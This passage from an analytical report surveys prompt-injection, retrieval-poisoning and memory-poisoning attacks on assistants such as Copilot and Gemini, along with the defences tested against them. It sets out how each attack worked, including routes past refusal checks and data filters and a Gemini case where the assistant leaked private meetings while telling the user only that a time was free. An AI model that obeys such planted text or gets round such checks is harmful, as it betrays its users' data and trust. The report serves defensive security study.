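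Sources differ on how much an attacker could have stolen. Reddy and Gujral describe Copilot retrieving internal data at the attacker's command. Ravia claims more narrowly that anything in the model's context could leak, including the chat history, the documents Copilot had fetched and details such as the user's name. If Ravia is right, the loss depended largely on what the victim had been asking about. A question about an acquisition, for example, would have put the relevant documents within the attacker's reach.

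Microsoft told Aim Labs that the flaw had affected no customers. The company fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, before the public announcement on 11 June, and customers had nothing to install.

Opinions differ on how new the attack was. Reddy and Gujral describe earlier injections as largely theoretical. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, a blog note that shares its title with Ravia's report, Willison (2025) calls the attack an extended variant of thefts that researchers had already shown in a dozen products, and he is right about the mechanism. Ravia argues that EchoLeak was new because, unlike earlier attacks, it neither needed the user to point the assistant at the malicious material nor tightly restricted what the attacker could take. EchoLeak also got past several safeguards in a row in a major commercial product, which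 is better evidence about those safeguards than a test on a mock application.

### A calendar invitation

In January 2026, the security company Miggo made public an attack on Google's Gemini assistant that needed no web addresses, unlike the last steps of EchoLeak. To answer questions about a user's schedule, Gemini reads the titles, times, guests and descriptions of events in Google Calendar. Anyone who can invite the user to a meeting can write one of those descriptions.

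Miggo's researchers sent an invitation with instructions in the description. Nothing happened until the user asked Gemini a routine question, such as whether they were free on Saturday. Gemini then read the calendar, including the invitation, and followed the instructions. It summarised the user's meetings for a particular day, including private ones, and put the summary in the description of a new event it created. It told the user only that the time was free.

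The attacker then opened the new event and read the summary. According to Miggo, many companies' calendar settings made the event visible to the attacker. A stranger who can send invitations but can't see the victim's calendar would get nothing this way, so a colleague or business partner was probably better placed to use the attack. Miggo doesn't say how common such settings are or how often its attempts succeeded.

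Each component behaved reasonably for a calendar. Google Calendar accepted an invitation, as people expect. Gemini read the description because descriptions often contain details the user wants. The event-creation tool accepted Gemini's request as the user's own, and the sharing settings showed the new event to the usual people. The mistake was letting a guest's text decide which tool Gemini called.

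Google already had a separate language model checking for malicious prompts, but Miggo's text got through because it read like a user asking for help with a regular chore. This fits the finding of Ye and colleagues that models judge who is speaking largely by style. A filter for suspicious web addresses would not have helped, because the data left through a tool call, one of the channels on Microsoft's list, rather than through a web address. An obvious precaution would be to ask the user before creating the event, since a careful user who read the new description would have seen the private meetings in it.

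Miggo reported the flaw to Google, which confirmed and mitigated it. Neither Miggo nor SiliconANGLE's news report of 19 January 2026, *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data*, explains what Google changed.

### When a link fills in the prompt

In the email and calendar attacks, the model retrieves the attacker's text. An attacker who gets a user to click a link can instead put text in the user's own message. For convenience, many AI websites accept a question as part of a web address, usually in a field named "q". Opening such a link places the text in the chat box and submits it as if the user had typed it.

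*Reprompt* (2026) describes how researchers at Varonis, a data-security company, used the feature against Copilot Personal, Microsoft's consumer assistant. When the victim clicked a link to a genuine Microsoft address, Copilot ran the attacker's prompt in the victim's logged-in session. The theft continued even if the victim closed the tab.

Training a model to rank its sources does little against this attack. The text is labeled as the user's and so carries the user's authority, which means a model that applied the ranking perfectly could still obey it. Marking outside text doesn't help either, unless the application treats the contents of a link as outside text. Unlike the model, the website can distinguish text that came from a link from text the user typed, and Varonis recommends adding the check there.

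Copilot usually wouldn't open a web address without a good reason, and it could remove sensitive data from the address first. The researchers got round the first safeguard by presenting the task as a puzzle that needed Copilot's help. The check for sensitive data applied only to the first web request, so when they asked Copilot to perform every action twice, it removed a test phrase from the address on the first attempt but sent it on the second. Varonis suspects that Microsoft had limited the check to save time.

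After Copilot contacted the attacker's server, the server replied with further instructions. In the published example, it requested the user's name, the time, the user's location, other information about the user, and finally a summary of their last conversation. Each request could build on the previous answer. Anyone who inspected the original link would have seen only the start of the attack, because the later instructions came from the server.

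The example shows that a single click could start an exchange in which the attacker chose the next question. Varonis, which sells data protection, also claims that there was no limit to the amount or type of data an attacker could extract, but the example doesn't establish that. Microsoft had patched the flaw by the time Varonis published its report in January, though the report doesn't explain how. Varonis says that Microsoft 365 Copilot, the product for companies, was not affected.

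Five months later, Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) reported a similar attack on Copilot Enterprise Search, which finds material in a worker's mail, meetings and files. The search page also accepted text from the "q" field, and Copilot treated that text as instructions as well as search terms. Varonis was surprised that the method still worked in a product with supposedly stronger safeguards.

To get the data out, the researchers had Copilot search the victim's mail and put an email's title into the address of an image. Microsoft had anticipated harmful formatting in Copilot's answers. Its software wrapped each answer in a block that the browser would show as plain text, but only once the answer was complete. Copilot displays its answers as it writes them, so the browser briefly treated the image as real and requested it. The request, with the email's title in it, went out before the software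 wrapped the answer. Programmers call this a race condition because the result depends on which of two operations finishes first.

The browser's list of approved domains should still have stopped the request, but Bing was on the list. Bing offers a search by image, where the user gives the address of a picture and Bing's servers fetch it. The browser allowed the request to Bing, and Bing's servers then fetched the attacker's address with the email's title inside it, because the browser's policy doesn't apply to requests that Bing's servers make.

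A stolen title can expose a one-time code that someone uses to log in to another service. Varonis says the attack could reach anything the user could open, including salary records and acquisition plans. That is plausible given Copilot's permissions, though only a title is stolen in the published example.

Microsoft patched the attack chain, and The Next Web, a technology news site, reports that Microsoft assigned it the number CVE-2026-42824 on 4 June 2026. Varonis stresses that the attack needed all three flaws. Without the link, the attacker could not have controlled Copilot's answer, without the race condition, the image would have stayed plain text, and without Bing, the browser would have blocked the request.

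### ChatMate

Assistants that can run code may give stolen data another way out. Microsoft 365 Copilot writes and runs small Python programs to analyse spreadsheets and process documents. It runs them in a sandbox, a sealed environment meant to contain any damage they cause. The sandbox had no internet connection, so in theory code running in it lacked the third part of Willison's trifecta, the ability to send data out.

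In *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate*, Lahav (2026) describes how he escaped Copilot's sandbox. He works for Rubrik Zero Labs, the research group of another security company. His attack starts with a Word document that looks like routine business but has instructions hidden behind a white rectangle. The victim uploads it and asks Copilot to fill in some details. Copilot also reads the hidden text and runs the program it contains.

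Copilot refuses to run code that appears to be inspecting its surroundings. Lahav disguised his program as a harmless performance test, and the safety check usually accepted the program because the check assessed code by its apparent purpose. In rare cases, Copilot examined the hidden part and refused to run it.

The remaining steps were conventional hacking. A flaw in the sandbox gave the program full control inside it. A service on the host machine accepted requests from the sandbox without requiring credentials, and a flaw in how it handled file names let the program write files outside the folder meant for them. The program could then take control of the host, which, unlike the sandbox, could reach the internet.

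At first Lahav used this route only to send out documents that passed through the sandbox, a small part of what Copilot can read. Then he noticed that the connection could also carry instructions in. The hidden text made Copilot treat the program's output as its next instructions and send the results back into the sandbox. The attacker could type a request, read Copilot's full answer and decide what to ask next, until the conversation reached its maximum length. Copilot carried out each request with the victim's access to mail, files, calendar and chats.

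Lahav calls this "remote prompt execution" and presents ChatMate as the first documented case. He acknowledges that Reprompt used a closely related loop, in which the attacker's server chose each new instruction based on earlier answers. Reprompt used Copilot's normal ability to open web pages, while ChatMate had to break out of a sandbox first. ChatMate also gave a human attacker complete answers to arbitrary requests, which Varonis had not publicly shown with Reprompt.

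Lahav could not reach other customers' environments from the host because Microsoft's isolation between customers held. Microsoft had fixed the flaws before he recorded his demonstration of the full chain, so he simulated the internet connection to the attacker and kept everything else real. The attack also required a victim to upload the document, though Lahav argues that any other injection method, such as EchoLeak's email or Reprompt's link, could start the same chain.

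Lahav reported the flaws on 10 February 2026. Microsoft fixed the one inside the sandbox on 19 March and the route to the host in mid-April. The second flaw, CVE-2026-32193, has a severity score of 8.8 out of 10. Callahan, writing for the news site Forkast, dates the patch to June, but Lahav's own timeline is the better source. Callahan also notes that the flaw is officially classified as an ordinary path traversal flaw in Azure Kubernetes Service, Microsoft's system for running software in the cloud. Someone who read only that entry might not learn that the flaw could help an attacker read mail through an AI assistant.

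### What the repairs closed

The four Copilot cases cover about a year and a half, from the report of EchoLeak to the publication of ChatMate. The table lists them by repair date.

| Case and product | How the text got in | How the data got out | What is public about the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | An email that Copilot retrieved | An image request that Teams passed on | Complete in May 2025; reportedly stripped some links and images from outside content and let customers restrict the use of outside mail |
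| Reprompt, Copilot Personal | A link that filled in the prompt | Web requests by Copilot itself | In place by January 2026; no details |
| ChatMate, Microsoft 365 Copilot | A document that the victim uploaded | A connection through the sandbox's host | The sandbox flaw in March 2026 and the host flaw in April; nothing about the injection |
| SearchLeak, Copilot Enterprise Search | A link that filled in the prompt | An image request that Bing passed on | In place by June 2026; no word on which of the three flaws Microsoft fixed |

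Only ChatMate has a public record that clearly shows what Microsoft fixed. For EchoLeak, the details come from Reddy and Gujral, who rely partly on reports. If they are right, Microsoft removed the less common kind of link, along with embedded images, from outside content before Copilot read it. That would remove a ready-made link from an attacker's email, but it would not by itself stop the model from writing a new one from a description. Microsoft may therefore also have changed the filter on Copilot's answers, as its stated policy suggests.

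EchoLeak in 2025 and SearchLeak in 2026 ended in almost the same way, with an image request to an approved Microsoft service that then contacted the attacker. EchoLeak used Teams and SearchLeak used Bing. Ravia's report had reproduced the Copilot page's list of approved domains, and Bing was already on it. Anyone repairing EchoLeak could have checked every service on that list for the same behaviour. Either nobody did so thoroughly, or the check missed Bing's image search.

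The attack that uses a link to fill in a prompt also returned. Varonis reported it in Copilot Personal in January 2026 and found it working in Enterprise Search by June. The first repair may still have worked, because the two are separate products and Microsoft may have fixed only one of them. Either way, customers were exposed to a known attack in the product with access to their companies' files.

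Both examples are hard to reconcile with Microsoft's policy of looking for variants of every flaw that researchers report. In the company's defence, no case shows an attacker reusing exactly the same flaw in the same product after a repair. Such repairs also make theft harder, even if they don't end it. The later attacks took considerable work. Lahav needed five separate flaws in Microsoft's cloud software, and he put the project aside for about a month because he could find no practical use for what he had found.

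Four cases are also a small and uneven sample. Security companies publish the attacks that worked, preferably on products their customers use. Microsoft fixed other flaws that the public knows much less about. The vulnerability database GCVE (2026) lists one from March, an "AI command injection" that could let an outsider obtain information from Microsoft 365 Copilot. Rewterz's *Critical Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaws Expose Data* (2026) reports three more disclosure flaws from May, which Microsoft repaired on its own servers. These notices don't explain how the data would have got out, so it's unclear whether the same channels keep reopening.

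No public account of the four repairs describes a change that would make Copilot's model reliably ignore a stranger's instructions. A vendor can stop a particular theft without such a change. After the April repair, a document like Lahav's might still have caused Copilot to run its program, but the program would have had no known way out of the sandbox.

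## How can a planted document change an answer without giving any instructions?

An assistant that looks things up usually answers from the documents it finds, so an attacker who can add a false document may be able to change the answer without giving the model instructions. Researchers call this retrieval poisoning, or knowledge poisoning. Unlike the emails and invitations in the attacks on Copilot and Gemini, which contained instructions, a poisoned document can consist entirely of ordinary but false statements.

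### How retrieval chooses documents

Many retrieval systems compare the embeddings of short stored texts with the embedding of the question. An encoder, which is a small model trained for the purpose, computes these embeddings, also called vectors, in advance for the stored texts and on arrival for the question. The software then scores every stored text $T$ against the question $Q$:

$$S(Q,T)=\mathrm{Sim}\big(f_Q(Q),\,f_T(T)\big)$$

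Here $f_Q$ and $f_T$ are the encoders for questions and texts, which may be the same model. $\mathrm{Sim}$ measures how similar two vectors are. A common choice is the dot product, which multiplies the corresponding numbers in the two vectors and adds the results. The software fetches the $k$ texts with the highest scores and puts them in the context, and the language model answers from them.

Suppose a shop's AI assistant fetches two texts for each question ($k=2$), and a customer asks how many days they have to return a kettle. Each vector in this example has two numbers, though real ones have hundreds or more. The question's vector is (0.80, 0.60).

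| Stored text | Vector | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Planted text that repeats the question and says 7 days | (0.70, 0.71) | 0.99 |
| Instructions for printing a return label | (0.60, 0.80) | 0.96 |
| The shop's returns policy, which allows 30 days | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.94 |
| Delivery times | (0.00, 1.00) | 0.60 |

The policy's score is 0.80 × 0.96 + 0.60 × 0.28, or about 0.94. Without the planted text, the assistant fetches the label instructions and the policy, and tells the customer the deadline is 30 days. The planted text pushes the policy down to third place, so the assistant no longer fetches it. The only deadline left in the context is 7 days, so the model gives that instead.

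The score depends on how close a text is to the question in meaning, not on whether it is true. *Trustworthy RAG* (2026) describes this as treating relevance as a proxy for truth.

### Two conditions for a poisoned text

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) set out two conditions for a planted text. The retrieval condition requires the text to be among the $k$ texts the software fetches. The generation condition requires it to lead the model to the attacker's chosen answer, which they test by giving the model the planted text alone.

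The conditions can conflict, because a plain copy of the question would score very high but contain no false answer, while a convincing false article might score too low to be retrieved. Zou and colleagues therefore had a language model write a short false passage and put the question itself in front of it, since no other text would match the question more closely. The attacker needs no access to the assistant's encoder or language model. A second version, which assumes access to the encoder, uses an automated search to replace the question with words that raise the score further.

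### The PoisonedRAG experiments

The researchers used three public collections of texts. Natural Questions (2.7 million texts) and HotpotQA (5.2 million) come from Wikipedia, and MS-MARCO (8.8 million) comes from web pages that Microsoft gathered with Bing. For each collection, they picked 100 questions with short factual answers and had GPT-4 invent a wrong answer to each. They then planted five texts per question, each containing a false passage of about 30 words, and had the software fetch five texts for each answer.

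Google's PaLM 2, the researchers' default model, answered 70% to 83% of these questions correctly before the attack. The table shows how often it gave the attacker's answer afterwards, depending on what they planted.

| Planted text | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question only | 3% | 6% | 2% |
| The false passage only | 69% | 100% | 57% |
| An order to give the chosen answer to the question | 62% | 93% | 71% |
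| The question and the false passage | 97% | 99% | 91% |

The false passage combined with the question succeeded more often than the direct instruction on all three collections. Its success rate ranged from 88% to 99% across eight models, including GPT-4.

The software fetched only five texts for each question, so the five planted among 2.7 million usually filled all the space for evidence. Their share of the context matters far more than their share of the collection. Few users asking about other topics would notice anything. When Zou and colleagues asked 1,000 unrelated questions, planted texts turned up for 0.3% of them and changed none of the answers.

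More elaborate systems gave the attacker's answer somewhat less often. Self-RAG and CRAG, which assess the retrieved texts before using them, gave it 73% to 87% of the time. An agent that could search several times gave it 52% to 72% of the time.

The researchers also tried several defences. Rewording the question before the search reduced the attack's success rate from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions, from 99% to 93% on HotpotQA and from 91% to 79% on MS-MARCO. A filter that used a language model to detect unnatural text could not pick out the planted passages without flagging many legitimate ones, because GPT-4 had written the planted text fluently. Removing exact duplicates made no difference, since each planted text was worded differently.

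These rates apply once the attacker's text is in the collection. The researchers added the texts to their own copies, whereas a real attacker would have to edit a Wikipedia page or get a web page indexed. Zou and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit at least 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. In their tests, the attacker also knew the exact wording of each question.

The scoring slightly favours the attack as well. A response counted as a success if it contained the attacker's answer anywhere. In one case, GPT-4 replied that John Williams wrote the music for *The Phantom of the Opera* in an alternate universe, but that Andrew Lloyd Webber wrote it in ours. When the researchers checked the responses by hand, the attack's success rate against GPT-4 on Natural Questions fell from 97% to 92%. *Divide and Doubt* (2026) counts a success only if the response contains the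 false claim and leaves out the true one.

### Later attacks

Planting five texts for every question takes effort and leaves traces. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limits the attacker to one text per question and still reports better results than earlier attacks. *One Shot Dominance*, by Chang, Li and colleagues, also relies on a single document and targets harder questions than earlier attacks could handle.

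When an attacker plants only one text, its wording matters more. *DenialRAG* (2026) describes a document that names the true answer, denies it and gives a false one instead. Zou and colleagues had found that some planted texts failed because they happened to mention the true answer, which the model then gave. In *DenialRAG*, the true answer is included deliberately, so that the denial resolves the conflict between the two answers before the model does. No attack or defence in the paper's tests was the strongest in every setting.

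A high retrieval score isn't enough for a planted document to change an answer. *ToxicRAG* (2026) reports that its single-document attack outperformed competing attacks in eleven of twelve combinations of document collection and model and tied in the twelfth, though some of those attacks often placed their texts higher in the retrieval results. The comparison uses single runs and the paper doesn't claim statistical significance, but the results fit the idea that getting retrieved and persuading the model are separate conditions.

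In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues ran comparable tests of 13 attacks and 7 defences. The attacks worked well on standard sets of questions but much less well on expanded versions of them, which is a good reason not to expect success rates above 90% everywhere. More advanced designs, including agents and assistants that hold long conversations, were still vulnerable.

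A stronger model won't necessarily see through false documents. *InceptionRAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that spreads its material over several documents, none of which contains the whole falsehood. When the software retrieves them together, the model combines them and deduces the false conclusion itself. Models that reasoned better were more vulnerable to this attack. Because the attack is built to exploit reasoning, the finding doesn't mean that a stronger model is also more likely to accept a crude false statement.

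### A false report in a company's files

Many employees can write to their company's document store, even though it may seem safer than the web. In *ConfusedPilot*, RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues (2024) tested what a dishonest employee could do to Microsoft 365 Copilot. In their fictional company, a regional manager's report shows that sales of fleece jackets are rising. A saleswoman then shares a false report in the same format, showing that sales are falling and recommending that the operation be closed. An executive then asks Copilot about jacket sales.

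The false report alone failed. Copilot described both reports, pointed out that they disagreed and linked to each. RoyChowdhury and colleagues assume that the executive would become suspicious and trace the false report to its author.

The attack worked once the saleswoman added a sentence claiming that her report overrode all others. Copilot then presented only her figures, no matter where in the report the sentence appeared. When she added a request not to cite the document, supposedly for privacy reasons, Copilot also left out the link to it. When she marked the report as confidential, Copilot refused to answer the question, although the honest report was still available.

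These added sentences are instructions, or close to it, so most of *ConfusedPilot* mixes poisoning with injection. One version is harder to classify because it first makes a factual claim, that the report is the most recent and other information is out of date, and then adds that nobody should use the older material.

Copilot reported the conflict, while the models in the *PoisonedRAG* tests usually chose one version of the facts. One likely reason is that Zou and colleagues had told their models to give short answers, which left little room for both versions. Copilot was writing a summary for an executive and could include both.

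RoyChowdhury and colleagues also ran a test in which the saleswoman shared a false report without any added sentences, then deleted it. Copilot kept answering from a stored copy for about 42 seconds on average, and its answers included a link that no longer worked. In the published example, it gave only the false version, and the researchers don't explain why the honest report was missing. An attacker could rarely time a deletion that well, but the test shows that removing a bad document doesn't immediately remove its effect.

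The researchers found that their attacks took from about one minute to twelve minutes to affect Copilot, but did not report success rates. Copilot has also changed since 2024.

### Product recommendations and AI search

When an assistant searches the web, anyone who can publish a page can try to poison its answers. Zou and colleagues name Bing, Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity as systems that answer from retrieved text. They write that an attacker might, for example, want an assistant to favour one brand or to report falsely that a company faces bankruptcy.

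To meet the retrieval condition, a seller has to get a page into the search results, which companies already pay specialists to do. The seller may be able to meet the generation condition without deception, because a page that praises a kettle and compares it with weaker rivals can influence a recommendation even if every sentence on it is true.

The success rates in *PoisonedRAG* don't carry over to this case. The researchers could count successes because every target question had one correct answer, but "Which kettle should I buy?" doesn't have one. Search engines also rank pages by more than similarity to the question, and customers word their questions in many ways. Of the paper's three document collections, MS-MARCO is the closest to AI search because it contains web pages. The attack on PaLM 2 was least effective there, though it still succeeded 91% of the time.

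A seller needs much less influence over an answer than an attacker who wants an assistant to name the wrong composer, since moving a product from third place to first may be enough. Wang and colleagues tested assistants that choose between options and found that a provider's text could strongly shift a simulated user's choice. But that text asked the assistant for help, so they measured a form of injection.

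Shoppers can allow for a seller's bias when they know a claim comes from the seller. An assistant can hide that source by repeating the claim in its own words. The shopper then sees a recommendation from an apparently neutral adviser, much as bunq's customers would have seen a stranger's message under the bank's name.

### Trust in authority and trust in truthfulness

In the kettle example, the developer told the assistant to answer from the shop's documents, and the customer asked about a deadline. The model did what both asked. It never treated a document as an instruction, so it could score perfectly on Zverev and colleagues' separation measure and still tell the customer that the deadline was 7 days. StruQ's reserved tokens or ASIDE's rotated embeddings would correctly mark the planted text as data, but the model would still use that text to answer the question.

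A planted document without instructions exploits the assistant's readiness to accept what a source states as fact, whereas an injected instruction exploits its readiness to let a source decide what it does. A developer can prevent a stranger's email from deciding what the assistant does and lose little, because the assistant can still read the email and report what it contains. But if the assistant treated no document as credible, the developer would have no reason to have it retrieve documents.

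This difference determines what knowledge a defence requires. An assistant can follow a rule against taking instructions from tool output without knowing anything about kettles, sales figures or composers. But it needs to know about the shop to decide whether a returns period is 7 or 30 days, and no label on the text can supply that knowledge. An outdated policy page would produce the same wrong answer as a planted one, with no attacker involved.

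Separating instructions from data still helps when an attacker relies on both a planted instruction and false data. In the jacket test, if Copilot had ignored the sentence about overriding other reports, it would presumably have presented the two reports side by side again. The saleswoman would then have had only the false figures, which had already failed on their own.

### A buyer's refund claim

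Some false statements raise the question of which source the agent should rely on. In *Beyond Instruction Override*, Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) study what they call task tampering, in which planted text changes the outcome of a task the agent is already doing. In one of their cases, a user asks an agent to settle a dispute over damaged goods and to base the refund on the platform's order record. The record authorises $899.99, but the buyer's evidence includes a claim that the refund should be $1,074.99.

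Zhang and colleagues count this as an injection, even if the buyer's text contains no command, because the user made the order record, not the buyer, the authority on the amount. If the user had only asked what reason the buyer gave for wanting a refund, a lie about the damage would be misinformation, since the buyer is the proper source for that answer. The task can therefore determine whether a false statement is an injection or misinformation.

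Their benchmark has 90 such cases, set in office work, software maintenance and an online marketplace. For each case, they wrote attacks that aim at the same harmful result in up to six ways. The buyer might demand the larger refund outright, invent a policy that requires it, warn that a smaller one will cause a chargeback, or state that the larger sum is the authorised total. They tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5. The table gives average results for some of the defences, with attack success rates in the first three columns.

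| Defence | All attacks | Outright demands | False claims about the current state | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0% | 15.0% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| Spotlighting, which marks outside text | 15.6% | 12.7% | 18.9% | 98.7% |
| Sandwich, which repeats the user's request | 10.4% | 6.3% | 15.8% | 98.5% |
| DRIFT's isolator, which removes suspected injections | 6.6% | 2.4% | 12.1% | 98.0% |
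| Progent, which restricts tool calls | 15.4% | 12.4% | 18.1% | 74.9% |
| CaMeL, which tracks where values come from | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 13.3% |

Spotlighting marks text as data, so, as expected, it made outright demands a little less effective but did nothing against false claims about the current state. In tests with GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the isolator completely removed 78% to 85% of demands, but only 26% to 34% of false claims about the state or about the meaning of a figure. Restricting tools had little effect because the agent was supposed to issue a refund anyway, and only the amount was wrong.

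CaMeL stopped almost every attack by requiring values such as a refund amount to come from trusted fields. Software can check that an amount came from the order record without knowing whether the buyer is lying. However, agents using CaMeL could rarely finish the task.

Such a check needs someone to decide which source governs which decision. Zhang and colleagues stated this in every user request, which few real users would do. Even so, their two reviewers agreed less often on whether a case met the authority condition (84.7%) than on the other two conditions (92.8% and 98.2%). The benchmark also leaves out false claims a source makes about matters it governs. If the order record is wrong, checking where the amount came from will not help.

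### Reputation, cross-checking and citations

One possible defence is to retrieve only from sources with a good reputation. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend lists of approved sources, labels that record where a text came from, and checks that the text is up to date. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) also starts with controls on where documents come from, followed by filters on what the software has retrieved.

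A list of approved sources would keep out a page from an unknown website, but most such lists would probably include Wikipedia, and the dishonest saleswoman had proper access to the company's files as an employee. Favouring recent material can help an attacker. *KEPo* (2026) presents a falsehood as an update to older knowledge, which led models to prefer it to the true version. The attack worked even on systems that store knowledge as a network of linked facts. Zou and colleagues did not test a filter on sources, so we can't tell from their figures how much filtering by reputation would have helped.

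Cross-checking a claim against other documents works only if the honest documents outweigh the planted ones, and in the *PoisonedRAG* tests a majority of honest documents was not enough. The table shows how often the attack succeeded for each number of planted texts among the five fetched.

| Planted texts among five | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
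| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

When the model was given one planted text and four honest ones, it gave the attacker's answer about half the time. The honest texts may not all have contained the correct answer, so that answer may not have had four times the support, but the model clearly wasn't choosing by how many texts supported each answer. Retrieving more texts made the attack less successful, but with 50 texts for each HotpotQA question, about five of them false, it still succeeded 41% of the time.

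Purpose-built systems compare or filter documents more carefully, but they can discard honest documents and introduce new mistakes. *GuardRAG* (2026) counts the honest documents a filter removes as well as the planted ones. *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) compared answers to the same questions with and without poisoning, and with and without a defence. The defences prevented some attacks, but they also led systems to give the attacker's answer in some cases where they hadn't before. Changing the criteria for success could change which defence ranked best, so a low attack success rate alone doesn't show that users get better answers.

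Some falsehoods, as in *InceptionRAG*, don't make any single document look suspicious. Others can't be checked against the collection because it contains no independent evidence. *Trustworthy RAG* proposes an agent that checks facts while the assistant is answering, but acknowledges that some cases require knowledge of the outside world.

Citations leave the checking to the user. In the jacket test they worked at first, since the executive could see two reports with two different authors. But a sentence in the false report suppressed its citation, and after the deletion the link led nowhere. Software that attaches a link to every retrieved text, whatever the model writes, would prevent the suppression. The user would still have to open the link and know enough to doubt what it shows, and RoyChowdhury and colleagues did not test how often real readers do that.

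## How can an attack outlast one conversation or spread to other people?

An attacker's text usually stops working when the conversation ends, because the next conversation starts with a fresh context. It can last longer if the assistant saves the text and reads it back later. If the assistant puts the text in something people share, such as a report or email, it can also reach a colleague's assistant.

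### What assistants save

Many assistants now keep a memory of their users, which Microsoft (2026) says can include personal preferences, details of past projects and contacts, and explicit instructions, such as a request to cite sources in every summary. The application stores these as short notes and adds them to the context of later conversations. Assistants also summarize long sessions and, in office software, write whole documents that may become sources for other documents.

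In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways planted text can persist. It can stay in a mailbox, calendar or file store until a search retrieves it, as the EchoLeak email did. Or it can be saved in the assistant's own memory, where it no longer has to match what the user asks about. Brodt and colleagues write that memory guarantees reactivation, but it guarantees at most that the text enters the context, since the model may still ignore it.

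### Why an assistant trusts its own notes

An assistant's own writing deserves little trust in principle, and OpenAI's *Model Spec* gives a model's earlier messages no authority, the same as a web page. But a saved note may carry no record of where it came from, so once the assistant copies a sentence from a stranger's website into memory, it can look like something the user wanted remembered. The model can't ignore all instructions in memory, because users put real ones there.

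Style probably matters too, since imitations of a model's own reasoning worked so well in tests by Ye and colleagues. Johann Rehberger writes in *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, on his blog Embrace The Red, that attackers often get a model to repeat planted instructions because it is then more likely to act on them. Neither observation shows how much more likely a model is to follow instructions in a saved note than in the page the note came from.

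The delay also helps the attacker. In a June post on protecting memory, Microsoft (2026) points out that a planted memory can act long after the original conversation, when the user is less alert and the cause is harder for investigators to find.

### Rehberger's memory attacks

Memory poisoning means planting false facts or instructions in an assistant's memory. Rehberger demonstrated it on ChatGPT in September 2024, in an attack he called SpAIware. When the victim had ChatGPT read a web page, instructions on the page led it to save a memory. According to Brodt and colleagues, the saved instructions were then included in every later conversation, whatever the user asked, and made ChatGPT keep sending data to the attacker.

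A month later, Rehberger planted a memory that told ChatGPT to keep fetching new commands from a public page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. This let an attacker change the instructions after planting the memory. Security engineers call such a link "command and control", and Brodt and colleagues consider this the first case that worked through prompts alone.

Rehberger also attacked the memory feature that Microsoft 365 Copilot gained in 2025. His victim uploaded what looked like a biography of Albert Einstein and asked for a summary. Copilot gave a normal one, then asked whether the information had been helpful. Any answer triggered a hidden instruction to save a memory. From then on, whenever the victim pasted a password or code into a conversation, Copilot displayed a small web page that made the browser request a file from the attacker's server, with the password or code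 included in the file's address.

Waiting for the user's answer can help an attack get past some safeguards that allow a tool call only if it seems to follow from what the user has just said, because a "yes" can make the attacker's call look like the user's choice. Copilot did show "Memory updated" in small type under the user's message. Microsoft reported the memory flaw fixed in December 2025 and closed the route for sending data out in March 2026.

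### CoSnitch

Varonis, the company behind the Reprompt and SearchLeak reports, found three flaws in Copilot Personal and reported them to Microsoft in December 2025 (*CoSnitch*, 2026). Two of the flaws together let an attacker steal data from connected services such as Gmail with one click by the victim, as in Reprompt. The researchers learned how to make a link run a prompt by asking Copilot why that was impossible. Copilot's answer about its protections included an undocumented setting that made it possible.

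The third flaw, which poisoned the memory, needed no special link. The victim asked Copilot to summarise a web page. Copilot fetched the full text, including a passage hidden from human readers. The model followed its instructions and saved a memory, then returned an ordinary summary.

In one demonstration, the researchers told Copilot that a known software flaw posed no risk. An employee who asked about the flaw weeks later could have received that claim as Copilot's advice. A seller could use the same method to make Copilot favor a brand.

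Changing the password, ending all sessions and re-enrolling the device are standard steps after a break-in, but they would not have removed the memory. They shut out an intruder who relies on stolen access, which this attacker no longer needed. Varonis calls the change permanent, which slightly overstates it, since the user could delete the memory in the settings. But a victim would first have to suspect the memory, and Varonis thinks most users never check those settings.

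Microsoft patched the flaws on 18 August 2026. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reports that the flaws share the number CVE-2026-24301 and a severity score of 8.8 out of 10, and that Microsoft fixed them on its own servers without disclosing what it changed. Varonis saw no sign that anyone had used the attack. It doesn't give a success rate.

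Rehberger had also planted memories in the consumer version of Copilot, using an uploaded file, and Microsoft reported the flaw fixed on 6 December 2025. Varonis's route through a web page stayed open until August. According to iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm*, Håkon Måløy, a Norwegian data scientist, showed that a malicious page could also save a memory when the victim used the "Summarise with Copilot" feature, and Microsoft fixed this for all its customers. The repairs apparently blocked particular routes into the memory but left Copilot able to save text from a source the user hadn't vouched for.

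Microsoft's June post describes broader protections in Microsoft 365 Copilot. A classifier inspects text before Copilot saves it and removes suspected injections. A second check compares each explicit attempt to save a memory with what the user wanted. This check could catch injections the classifier misses, because a user who only asks for a summary of a page has given Copilot no reason to save anything, however innocent the text looks. It may have more trouble with an injected instruction that takes effect only after the user says yes.

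Copilot also records memory changes in the customer's audit logs. As recently as April, Rehberger had quoted Microsoft's documentation as saying that it didn't, and he called the lack of logging indefensible for a feature that was on by default. He would let an assistant save a memory automatically only if the user's original message clearly asked for it. Otherwise, he would have the assistant suggest the memory and let the user decide.

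### The first email worm

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to another. Text can spread in a similar way if it includes an instruction to copy it into the assistant's output and other people's assistants read that output.

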